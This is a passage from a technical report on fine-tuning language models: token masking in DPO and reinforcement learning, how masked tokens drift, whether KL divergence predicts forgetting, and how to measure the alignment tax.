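Masking a token removes only the updates that come from the loss on that token. The token stays in the context, so it still affects the model's predictions of later tokens. It also stays in the vocabulary, so when training makes "Canberra" more likely at an unmasked position, every alternative there becomes less likely, including words masked elsewhere. Because the model uses the same parameters at every position, an update from an unmasked token can also change the predictions at a masked one.

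The mask also removes some resistance to drift. In ordinary DPO, when a word in the chosen response becomes less probable, the margin narrows and the loss rises, so training tends to raise the word's probability again. Once a developer masks that word, the loss no longer depends on its probability, and so no longer opposes changes to it that come from training on other tokens.

Masking may also strengthen the updates on the remaining tokens. Saini and colleagues point out that the factor $\sigma(-m)$ now depends only on the unmasked part of the margin. If the unmasked tokens contribute 2 to the margin and the masked ones 1, the mask raises this factor from 0.05 to 0.12, which makes the update on that pair about two and a half times as strong.

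In reinforcement learning, a mask sets the advantage of selected tokens to zero. This is risky when the model reasons step by step, because masking everything but the final answer would train it to state a better answer after the same reasoning, but the reasoning is what has to improve.

### Formatting markers and identical openings

An early use of masks in preference training was to protect formatting. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes masking the special tokens that mark the header and the end of a message, in both chosen and rejected responses. When the DPO loss included these tokens, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of a response or stopped abruptly. Meta's explanation was that the loss pushes the probability of the same token both up and down. As with the full stop in the example, the two pushes on the end marker do not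 cancel. *WavAlign* (2026), which trains spoken dialogue models, generalizes the idea and lets the developer restrict preference updates to selected positions in a mix of speech and text.

In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) masked identical openings instead. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning paths from search trees. For each problem, they paired a path to the right answer (the chosen response) with a path to a wrong one (the rejected response). The two often shared their first steps, and the mask set the log-probabilities of those steps to zero in both responses.

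Masking an identical opening should change nothing in ordinary DPO, because the opening's contribution already cancels between the two responses. The same is true of conservative DPO, the variant used in this experiment, which allows for mislabelled pairs but depends on the same margin. The full loss also included an SFT term for the chosen response. Masking the opening in that term would have had an effect, but Yin and colleagues describe the mask only as a change to the DPO loss.

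The results fit this analysis. Adding the mask raised accuracy on four of seven tests and lowered it on three. The largest gain was 4 points, on a planning test where the model solved only 12.6% of problems. There are no repeated runs, so these differences could be ordinary variation between runs.

Masking a shared opening does matter when the loss keeps the opening's gradients from cancelling, as SimPO does when responses differ in length. GRPO has a similar problem because it averages the loss over each response's length. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the gradients from an opening shared by every response would cancel if they were weighted equally, but the averaging gives tokens in shorter responses more weight.

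### Letting training choose the mask

*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network to choose the tokens during preference training, so developers do not have to. The network takes the reference model's internal state at each token as input and outputs a weight. A final step sets negative values to zero, which lets the network remove tokens completely. The network can produce two masks, one for the tokens' contributions to the reward and one for their KL divergence from the reference model.

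The KL mask makes drift harder to limit, because it is designed to keep only the important tokens close to the reference model and let the others move. When Christopoulou and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews, their method reached much larger divergences than the alternatives, with little or no drop in reward. The loss also subtracts the masked divergence on the rejected response from that on the chosen one, so training can lower the loss by moving further from the reference model on rejected text.

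A learned mask also changes during training. In the film-review runs, the reward mask removed about 80% of tokens at first but as few as 20% by the end. The mask removed far fewer tokens in code generation, presumably because a program's correctness depends on nearly all of its text.

Masking gave the model more freedom to diverge, but the model lost less ability than it did with ordinary DPO. Before preference training for helpfulness and harmlessness, a 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 7.2 on a set of reasoning and instruction tests. Its average fell to 5.7 with DPO and to 6.7 with a single learned mask for both terms.

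### Masking frequent words

Saini and colleagues use the much simpler rule of masking the most common tokens. The 69 token types mentioned earlier, which make up 55.1% of response tokens in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, appear at similar rates in chosen and rejected responses. For their training runs, they counted the tokens in 4,000 preference pairs, regardless of which response people preferred, and masked every type that made up more than 0.2% of the total. This covered about 50 types, including "the", "and", commas, line breaks and the asterisks that mark bold text.

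To check whether such tokens carry any preference information, they used an existing reward model to rank edited responses and compared its rankings with human labels for the original responses.

| Text given to the reward model | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Complete responses | 67.8% |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% |
| Frequent tokens removed | 61.4% |
| The same number of random tokens removed | 56.7% |

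Frequent tokens alone did barely better than guessing, at 51.7%, and removing them did less harm than removing random tokens. But that figure may understate what frequent tokens contribute in a real sentence, because a string of articles and commas is very different from the text a reward model learns to score.

The next table compares ordinary DPO with the masked version. The first two scores are win rates and the third is a rating out of 10, all from language-model judges.

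| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO | 49.7% | 52.1% | 8.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, frequency mask | 52.8% | 53.4% | 8.53 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 50.4% | 34.9% | 7.66 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, frequency mask | 53.1% | 36.5% | 7.89 |

The improvement is consistent but depends heavily on the size of the mask. For the Llama model, masking about 25 token types gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 48.2%, and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both lower than with no mask. It is hard to see why a mask should hurt at 25 types, help at 50 and hurt badly at 100. Variation between runs may be larger than the reported uncertainty of about 0.7 points, and masking 50 may have helped only by chance.

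Masking 50 random token types gave 50.2%, about the same as ordinary DPO, but this is a weak control because most types are rare and a random selection covers very little text. In a separate count, Saini and colleagues needed about 20,900 random types to cover as many tokens as the 52 most frequent ones. They did not train a model with a random mask of that size.

They also compared the gradients of chosen and rejected responses at several DPO checkpoints. Leaving out the frequent tokens made the two gradients less similar at every checkpoint, which should reduce the entanglement that makes the probabilities of both responses fall together. They did not measure how far the masked tokens drifted.

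A developer should read the list of masked tokens before using it. Saini and colleagues' lists for three tokenizers all contain the end-of-response marker and several digits. Qwen's list has the digits 0 to 5, and its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. If the right answer is 23 and the wrong one is 28, this mask would remove the 3 but keep the 8, so training would discourage the wrong digit without directly encouraging the right one. Masking asterisks and line breaks also removes part of the signal about layout. That helps if bold text and lists are spreading by accident, but it is a drawback when people prefer lists, as they often do.

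### A strict mask compared with smaller weights

The best test of strict masking comes from a clinical setting. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to talk with autistic children in Chinese. The model should not agree with a child's wrong answer or follow the child off topic. After SFT on therapy dialogues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded acceptably in only 58% of test cases.

For preference training, GPT-4.1 edited a model's responses as little as possible to make bad ones acceptable or good ones unacceptable. This produced 912 training pairs. An algorithm then split the two responses in each pair into shared and edited parts by repeatedly finding their longest common stretch of text.

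TD-DPO changes the weights only in the rejected response, where edited tokens count double and shared tokens count half. The strict mask gives shared tokens a weight of zero in both responses. The table also includes versions that apply TD-DPO's weights to both responses or only to the chosen one. GPT-4.1 judged the answers to 182 test dialogues. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences that had already occurred in the same answer.

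| Weight of shared tokens (chosen, rejected) | Acceptable answers | Tokens per answer | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (DPO) | 86.81% | 17.8 | 4.13% |
| 0, 0 (strict mask) | 87.91% | 9.3 | 0.45% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 90.11% | 11.0 | 1.41% |
| 0.5, 1 | 80.77% | 17.2 | 5.28% |
| 1, 0.5 (TD-DPO) | 92.31% | 7.8 | 0.33% |

The strict mask scored 4.4 points lower than TD-DPO, and its answers were longer and more repetitive. Lai and colleagues conclude that shared tokens provide an anchor that training needs. But the gap is only eight answers out of 182, which could be due to chance, and the two methods also treat the chosen response differently. The version with weights of 0.5 in both responses is a closer comparison. It gave four more acceptable answers than the strict mask, but its answers were longer and more repetitive than the strict mask's. So the strict mask may have reduced accuracy somewhat,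 but this comparison does not support the claim that it caused the extra length and repetition.

The weights may also explain TD-DPO's advantage. A token in a shared opening has a weight of 1 in the chosen response and 0.5 in the rejected one, so its two contributions no longer cancel. Training pushes its probability up with a net weight of 0.5, much as an SFT term would. When only the chosen response has reduced weights, the net weight is −0.5, and training pushes the probability of the shared text down. That version had the most repetition and the fewest acceptable answers. The strict mask and the version with equal weights do not directly push the probability of a shared opening up or down.

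Lai and colleagues also measured drift on reference answers by teacher forcing. DPO and TD-DPO had moved about equally far from the SFT model on edited tokens, but DPO had moved further on shared tokens. TD-DPO also gave acceptable answers more often, so its smaller drift on shared tokens did not come from learning less. DPO made the model much less likely to stop at the end of a reference answer, while TD-DPO left this probability close to its original level. This supports Meta's decision to watch the end marker, but there is no such drift measurement for the strict mask.

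Most of these responses were under 20 characters, and the paired responses were only about 37% similar despite the instruction to make minimal edits. A strict mask could have quite different effects in a response with thousands of untargeted tokens.

### Masked tokens can keep drifting

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* that masked tokens drift in practice. Their method, EKSFT, is a form of SFT that prepares a model for later reinforcement learning. Training on a small set of worked solutions can make a model imitate their wording and lose the variety it needs to explore new solutions. EKSFT tries to prevent this by masking tokens where the model is uncertain or has already moved far from the reference model.

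In each batch, the method selects the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and the 20% with the largest KL divergence, then masks both groups. The groups overlapped substantially, so the mask covered about 27% of tokens on average. Even though these tokens were not trained on directly, the model became more certain at their positions and diverged further from the reference model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to gradients from the remaining tokens but do not report how large the changes were.

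They therefore added two terms for the set of masked tokens, $M$. One penalizes KL divergence from the reference model, and the other rewards entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unmasked}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M}\left[\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})_t - \lambda_H H_t\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{unmasked}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss averaged over the unmasked tokens, $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, and both strengths are 0.05. The extra terms need no target word, so they keep the distribution stable without training the model to produce particular words.

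The experiments trained two Qwen3 models on 3,000 mathematics solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four competition benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 41.0 | 39.1 |
| Mask only | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Mask and KL penalty | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Mask and entropy reward | 38.6 | 40.2 |
| Mask and both terms | 41.7 | 43.1 |
| Both terms on all tokens, no mask | 39.2 | 40.5 |

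Compared with ordinary SFT, the mask alone made the smaller model worse and the larger one better. Adding only the KL penalty made little difference to accuracy, and the clearest gains came from using both terms with the mask. The main evidence for penalizing masked tokens is therefore that they drifted, since the accuracy results do not show that the penalty helps by itself. A direct test would compare divergence at masked positions with and without the penalty.

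When the method selected 40% of tokens by each measure instead of 20%, the smaller model's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 45.7% to 35.0%. Masking a random 10% of tokens, with the same two extra terms, also gave 35.0%. The entropy reward may explain part of the random mask's result, since a random mask includes grammar and arithmetic tokens, where the model's predictions should have low entropy.

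EKSFT's rule also does a poor job of separating judged spans from untargeted tokens. In "Certainly! The capital of Australia is Canberra", the model is most uncertain about the opener and the city, so the rule would mask both. That suits the rule's original purpose, which is to preserve variety before reinforcement learning, but a developer who wants the model to name the right city needs a mask that keeps the city in the loss.

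### How to use a mask

No experiment discussed here combines a mask based on judged spans with a penalty on the masked tokens. The following procedure puts together the parts that have some support:

1. Mark the judged span and decide which other tokens the score may depend on. Leave intermediate steps unmasked unless sampled continuations show that they have little influence on success. Check the remaining tokens for digits, end markers and layout, which a general rule may have included by mistake.
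2. Keep the masked tokens in the context and in the vocabulary, and change only their weights in the loss. In DPO, apply the same weight to the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities. Try a weight of 0.5 alongside the strict mask, and calculate the net push on openings that both responses share.
3. Decide how to average the loss. If 10 tokens of a 1,000-token response remain, dividing their total by 1,000 makes the update 100 times weaker than dividing by 10.
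4. Add a KL penalty at the masked positions. In GRPO, the existing penalty can do this, but software that multiplies the whole per-token loss by one mask will remove the penalty along with the reward. DPO needs a separate term. Its texts are fixed, so comparing the full distributions at each position gives an exact gradient and avoids the problems with sampled estimates.
5. Train versions with and without the mask, and with and without the penalty. At equal reward, compare their divergence on masked and unmasked tokens, using texts from both the original and the trained model. Sample new responses as well, and check their length, repetition and endings.

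If the masked tokens have drifted about as far as they did in the unmasked run, most of their drift comes from updates to other tokens. Enlarging the mask would then remove more of the training signal without addressing the cause. A stronger penalty at the masked positions is a better next step, and if the drift also appears on unrelated prompts, the penalty should cover some of those prompts too.

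## Whether drift on the training task predicts forgetting

Measuring drift on the training prompts takes little compute, because training has already generated the responses and the only extra step is to run the reference model on them. No one can measure drift on everything else a model can do. If drift on the training task predicted forgetting, a developer could track this one measurement during training and skip many other tests.

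In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose as an empirical law that the larger a model's KL divergence from the original model on the new task, the more it forgets. They add that models trained with reinforcement learning forget less than models trained with SFT because they reach the same accuracy with a smaller divergence. Later studies found weaker relations, and under some conditions models that diverged more forgot less.

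### The evidence for the law

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can. They ran SFT and reinforcement learning with many settings and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting by how much the language model's scores fell on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and coding, and by how much worse the robot became at opening and closing drawers.

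With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT lowered those scores for every new task, most sharply for mathematics. SFT on the chemistry questions gave the same trade-off in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The researchers used a small image network so that they could repeat training hundreds of times. They first trained it to recognize handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. An answer counted as correct if it had the right parity, so any even digit was a correct label for a picture of a 4, and many different policies could be equally accurate.

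A quadratic curve relating forgetting to the reference-weighted divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Results from reinforcement learning and from SFT on two different sets of labels fell on the same curve. The policy-weighted divergence explained 93%. Changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in the network's internal activations explained 52% to 55%.

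For the language models, the same kind of curve had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of divergence and accuracy, but a weaker relation between divergence and forgetting would produce the same scatter.

A good fit alone does not show that divergence causes forgetting, because longer or more aggressive training can increase both. A better test holds accuracy fixed and changes only the divergence. For each digit, the researchers calculated the fully accurate distribution closest to the original network's predictions, which keeps the original proportions among the correct labels. They then trained a network with SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution. This network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

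The label sets differed in how far they would move the network from its starting point. In its first training, the network saw each of the five correct labels equally often. If it had learned this perfectly, always answering 0 for even digits would move it $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, in policy-weighted divergence. Choosing evenly between 0 and 4 would move it 0.92 nats, and the oracle labels would not move it at all.

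### Why a model's own samples keep it close

SFT pulls a model toward the text the developer supplies, even text the model would almost never write. Reinforcement learning can only reweight responses the model already produces. Suppose the original model names Canberra 60% of the time, usually begins with "Certainly" or "Sure", equally often, and uses a third opener 1% of the time. Each policy below always answers correctly.

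| Trained policy | Policy-weighted divergence, in nats |
|---|---|
| Canberra, with the openers in their old proportions | 0.5 |
| Canberra, always after "Certainly" | 1.2 |
| Canberra, always after the rare opener | 5.1 |

If the author of the SFT examples happens to prefer the rare opener, SFT moves the model toward the last row. In reinforcement learning, the model rarely samples that opener and gets no extra reward for using it.

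Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether GRPO forgets less than SFT because it trains on the model's own samples or because it penalizes wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, they also tried a version of GRPO that learned only from correct samples, and SimPO, which makes wrong answers less likely but, like SFT, takes all its text from elsewhere. The two methods that trained on the model's own samples stayed closer to the original model and forgot less.

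They also prove a version of the result. Keeping only the correct samples gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest policy-weighted divergence from the current policy. Repeatedly sampling, keeping the correct samples and fitting the policy to them converges to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent. The proof assumes that the model's possible distributions form a simple family, which is not true of neural networks in general, and that the fitting errors add up to a finite total.

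Ordinary training also takes a small gradient step instead of completing each fit, which changes the final policy. For a single choice with success rate $p$, the expected gradient on a correct answer's logit is $\pi(y)(1-p)$, so the logit of the more common of two correct answers rises faster. Suppose two correct answers start at 40% and 20%, and a wrong one at 40%. The closest policy with 99% accuracy gives the correct answers 66% and 33%, at a divergence of 0.46 nats. Small policy-gradient steps reach the same accuracy at about 88% and 11%, with a divergence of 0.59 nats. Imitating only the less common answer would produce a divergence of 1.55 nats. Reinforcement learning therefore stays fairly close to the starting policy but doesn't reach the closest accurate one, which may be why the oracle labels did better.

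Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, SFT on a larger model's answers raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points with no average loss on other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions.

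One of their comparisons fits poorly with the oracle result. They sampled answers from the original model, kept the correct ones and used them for SFT. By the proof in *RL's Razor*, these answers follow the always-correct distribution closest to the original model, so they should have been nearly ideal training data. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO, and its divergence was almost ten times as large. Training toward a nearby distribution can still end far from it, perhaps because SFT can overfit a fixed set of examples. Drawing fresh samples at the start of each pass through the data largely solved the problem.

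### Weaker and negative correlations

Chen and colleagues then tested the law on two small models, three tasks and three training methods. The table gives Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's reference-weighted divergence on the new task, followed by the average number of points it lost on other tasks.

| New task | SFT, own answers | SFT, larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
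| MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 796.7; 25.3 | 1254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |

Across all 18 combinations, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.27 for a straight-line fit. *RL's Razor* reports an $R^2$ of 0.71, but for a curve, which is a less strict test.

Part of the weakness comes from combining tasks with very different scales. GRPO on the arithmetic puzzle diverged more than SFT on MMLU did, but caused no forgetting, so a threshold that worked for one task would not work for another. Within each task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss, but divergence did not reliably rank the two kinds of SFT. In four of six comparisons between them, the one with the larger divergence forgot less, though some of these differences were small.

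*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) trained models to learn new facts from 5,000 invented news stories and 3,226 biomedical texts, using several variants of SFT and related methods. It then correlated the average divergence per token on the training text with losses on two tests.

| Model and training text | Instruction following | Mathematics |
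|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six runs, a limitation that Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. At that sample size, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in either direction to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and none of these does. The 95% interval for +0.54 runs from about −0.48 to 0.94. The negative values are therefore poor evidence that more drift protects a model, but they do show that a developer with a handful of runs cannot rely on seeing a relation between drift and forgetting.

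A KL penalty on the training text was just as unreliable. After training on the news stories, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.2% on mathematics with the penalty and 23.9% without it, but the Llama model scored lower on following instructions with the penalty (64.9%) than without it (68.1%).

### Five tasks in a row

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) give reinforcement learning its hardest test in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They argue that earlier studies made forgetting look mild by using old or narrow datasets. If a dataset came out years before a model, the model may have seen it many times in pretraining, which could make the tested ability hard to lose.

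Their benchmark, MRCL, trains a model that reads images and text on five tasks in sequence:

1. medical images, with 1,400 training examples
2. finding the shortest path through a map, with 1,500
3. geometry, with 5,300
4. visual puzzles, with 6,000
5. financial charts, with 8,000

The datasets date from May to October 2025. Luo and colleagues chose tasks on which the untrained model scored poorly and gave the correct answers low probability. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, usually for 600 steps per task, and retested the earlier tasks after each stage.

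Models trained with GRPO forgot a good deal. On navigation, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% right after learning the task, 27.8% after the geometry stage and 17.1% at the end. The 4-billion-parameter model finished at 15.3%, below the 20.8% it had scored before any training, and its average on 11 other image benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1%. SFT produced a lower average, 44.9%, but the SFT models trained on bare answers while the reinforcement learning models could reason first, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

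The next table shows what a KL penalty of 0.04 on the current task's prompts did. The averages cover all five tasks.

| Model and training | Accuracy right after each task | Accuracy at the end | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GRPO | 55.90% | 44.29% | 11.61 |
| 2B, GRPO with penalty | 48.82% | 42.32% | 6.50 |
| 4B, GRPO | 59.34% | 48.46% | 10.88 |
| 4B, GRPO with penalty | 58.67% | 52.15% | 6.52 |

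In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the penalty reduced the points lost to forgetting by about 40% in both models but did not prevent forgetting in either. It held back the smaller model's learning so much that final accuracy was lower than without the penalty. The larger model lost little on new tasks and ended 3.7 points higher. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say how much of the difference is chance. Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty fails to mitigate forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn, which is a stronger conclusion than their figures support.

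These results contradict the broad idea that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting, but they do not directly contradict *RL's Razor*, which makes a narrower claim about measured divergence and used no penalty in its main experiments.

### A bound based on the old tasks

Luo and colleagues argue that a penalty on the current task limits drift in the wrong place. What matters for an old task is how the model's responses to that task's prompts have changed. Let $D_{\text{old}}$ be the reference-weighted divergence over whole responses to old prompts, where the reference is the model as it stood after learning the old task. If rewards on that task span a range $B$, the average reward can change by at most

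$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{old}}}$$

The proof starts with a single prompt, where the average reward under two distributions can differ by at most $B$ times their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of responses. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Averaging the divergence over prompts before taking the square root, rather than after, never lowers the bound, so the bound also holds for the average over prompts.

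With rewards of 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats means accuracy has changed by at most 10 points. Over a 500-token response, that is only 0.00004 nats per token. At 2 nats, the limit is 100 points, which doesn't rule out any change in accuracy. Most of the models in this report have probably drifted past 2 nats on long responses.

The bound also doesn't show whether a larger divergence does harm. If the probability of opening with "Certainly" rises from 50% to 90%, the divergence is 0.51 nats and the bound allows accuracy to fall by 50 points, even though the answers may not change. The result is useful in practice because it shows that divergence should be measured on the old task's prompts. Applied to the new task's prompts, the same inequality limits only the change in reward on the new task.

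### Restraining the weights that moved most

Developers may no longer have the old prompts. For this case, Luo and colleagues propose Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), which protects individual weights and stores no old data. It starts from an approximation for small changes. If $\tilde\theta$ are the weights after the old task and $\theta$ the current ones, the average divergence per token on the old task is roughly

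$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k)^2$$

Here $F_k$, the Fisher information of weight $k$, measures how strongly that weight affects the model's log-probabilities on old-task responses. The formula ignores interactions between weights. Computing $F_k$ would require old responses and extra gradient calculations, so CPO instead uses how far each weight moved while the model was learning the old task. The reasoning is that a weight with a strong effect on the log-probabilities also gets larger gradients and so tends to move further.

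After each task, CPO takes the weights that moved most in each weight matrix or vector and adds them to a protected set $S$. The share is 10% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 2.5% for the larger ones. During the next task, it adds this penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S}|\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k|$$

The strength $\lambda$ is 100. The rest of the training follows GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The table compares versions of the method on the 4-billion-parameter model.

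| Training | Accuracy right after each task | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 70.07% | 55.93% |
| Protecting randomly chosen weights | 69.22% | 56.15% |
| Protecting the most-moved weights, squared penalty | 69.68% | 57.36% |
| CPO | 69.73% | 67.32% |

CPO retained far more and learned about as much. It also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 55.6% to 67.5%. The comparison with random selection shows that the choice of weights matters. The form of the penalty seems to matter as much, since squaring the changes removed most of the benefit. A squared penalty is very small for small changes, so many of them can add up. A squared penalty of a different strength might have worked better, though.

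The 2-billion-parameter model gained less, going from 49.9% to 53.8%, and finished at 23.7% on navigation. The larger models also lost some earlier abilities under CPO. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on the 11 other benchmarks rose to 64.3%, but its score on one test of everyday photographs fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

The theory behind the choice of weights is also weaker than the results. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, in which a weight moves in proportion to its gradients. The experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so the distance a weight moves depends much less on how large its gradients are. Under AdamW, a weight moves furthest when its gradients keep pointing in the same direction.

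Luo and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks and found it was much lower with CPO than with GSPO, especially in later stages, which fits their account. But comparing two methods can't show whether old-task divergence predicts forgetting better than new-task divergence does, and none of these studies compares the two divergences directly.

### When the new task can stand in for old ones

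The formula with $F_k$ helps reconcile the findings. The same change to the weights causes divergence on both tasks, but the amount depends on how sensitive each task is to each weight. Suppose a model has two weights, with sensitivities of 1 and 0.01 on the new task and 0.01 and 1 on the old task. Changing the first weight by 0.2 produces a divergence of 0.02 nats on the new task and 0.0002 nats on the old one. Changing the second by 2 also produces 0.02 nats on the new task, but 2 nats on the old one. A developer who measured divergence only on the new task could not tell these changes apart.

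If both tasks depend on the weights in similar ways, the two divergences rise together, and divergence on the new task is a usable proxy for divergence on the old one. Luo and colleagues say that this requires the old and new inputs to be close. The small image network may nearly meet that condition, because it handled digits and clothing with the same few layers. All its runs also used the same pair of tasks, so the ratio between the divergences was unlikely to vary much. Chen and colleagues combined different tasks and models, so that ratio could change from one data point to the next.

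The training method can also change the ratio. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues described earlier, SFT and reinforcement learning ranked in the same order by divergence on mathematics, the training task, as on instruction-following prompts, but the gap between them was much larger on the instruction-following prompts.

Reinforcement learning also has to change the model more on some tasks than on others. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy with two peaks, one for old behaviour and one that had to move to a new target. Reinforcement learning left the old peak nearly intact when the target was close, but began to disturb it as the distance grew from 4 to 6 units. MRCL selects tasks that the models do badly at and trains on five of them in a row. Both features could explain why forgetting was worse in MRCL than in the earlier studies.

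A language model can forget an ability that looks nothing like the new task, because it uses the same weights for both. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that distance between behaviours limits forgetting, but their model gives each behaviour its own parameters. In that model, when the training target includes the old behaviour, learning the new one disturbs the old only where the two overlap, and the upper bound on this disturbance shrinks exponentially as they move apart.

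### What to measure

A developer should measure divergence on the abilities that the model has to keep, which seldom requires the old training data. A few hundred prompts for each ability are a reasonable start, and the original model can write the responses before training begins. Comparing the original and trained models on these responses by teacher forcing gives the reference-weighted divergence in the bound. The developer should report divergence separately for each ability, because an average over all of them can hide a large change in one.

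Tests for forgetting should start with the skills that recent post-training improved. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that SFT on documents mainly damaged instruction following, mathematics and coding, the skills that post-training had improved most. Across seven tests, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. The gain and the loss are both calculated from the same post-trained score, so errors in that score inflate the correlation somewhat, but the pattern is still a sensible guide to which skills to test first.

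The developer should also score the model's answers to the same prompts, since divergence can rise without any loss of accuracy. When divergence rises and accuracy falls, the developer should include some of those prompts in the KL penalty.

Divergence on the training task is still worth logging, since a sudden rise is an early warning and takes little effort to detect. It is most informative for comparing runs that share a starting model, a task and a level of reward. To use it in place of other tests, researchers would have to show that it predicts forgetting in their particular set-up. If the true correlation were 0.5, they would need about 29 runs for an 80% chance of detecting it, which is far more work than testing the old abilities directly.

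When a model learns several tasks in sequence, the developer should keep the checkpoint from the end of each stage and compare later models with it on that stage's prompts. A model that scores low at one checkpoint may still have the ability. In the SFT run of the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on medical images fell from 69.1% to 43.0% during the puzzle stage, then recovered to 52.1% after training on financial charts, with no further medical examples. Some of the loss was probably a change in how the model answered. A developer can check for this by prompting the model with a few worked examples.

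## Measuring and limiting the alignment tax

A developer can estimate the alignment tax by giving the model the same ability tests before and after alignment training, with the same prompts and scoring rules, and subtracting one score from the other. The difference reflects any loss of ability, but also chance, the scoring program and changes in how the model answers.

### What a fair measurement needs

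An average score can hide losses on some questions behind gains on others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts how many questions go from right to wrong and how many go from wrong to right. A model that falls from 80% to 70% may have lost 10% of the questions and gained none, or lost 25% and gained 15%. In the paper's tests of widely used models, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly in culture and general knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics.

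Some of these changes are luck. On a test with $k$ options and accuracy $a$, a model that guesses when it does not know will get about $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all questions right by chance. Harmon and colleagues subtract the losses they expect from lucky answers that later turn out wrong:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

With four options and a fall from 80% to 70%, the correction is 2% of the questions. The formula assumes that the second time, the model is as likely to answer a question it first guessed correctly as any other question. If it still has to guess on those questions, it will get three quarters of them wrong, and the correction should be 5%. Harmon and colleagues also sampled answers at random, which causes more answers to change. Testing the original model twice would show how many.

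Measuring an alignment tax requires several training seeds because many reported taxes are small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of improving alignment during pretraining, reports an average loss of 2 to 4 points and notes that reshuffling the data may explain some of the variation.

A small study can miss a real loss, so the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that an ability survived. In an equivalence test, which is stricter, the developer sets the largest acceptable change in advance, such as 5 points, and counts the ability as preserved only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change falls within that limit.

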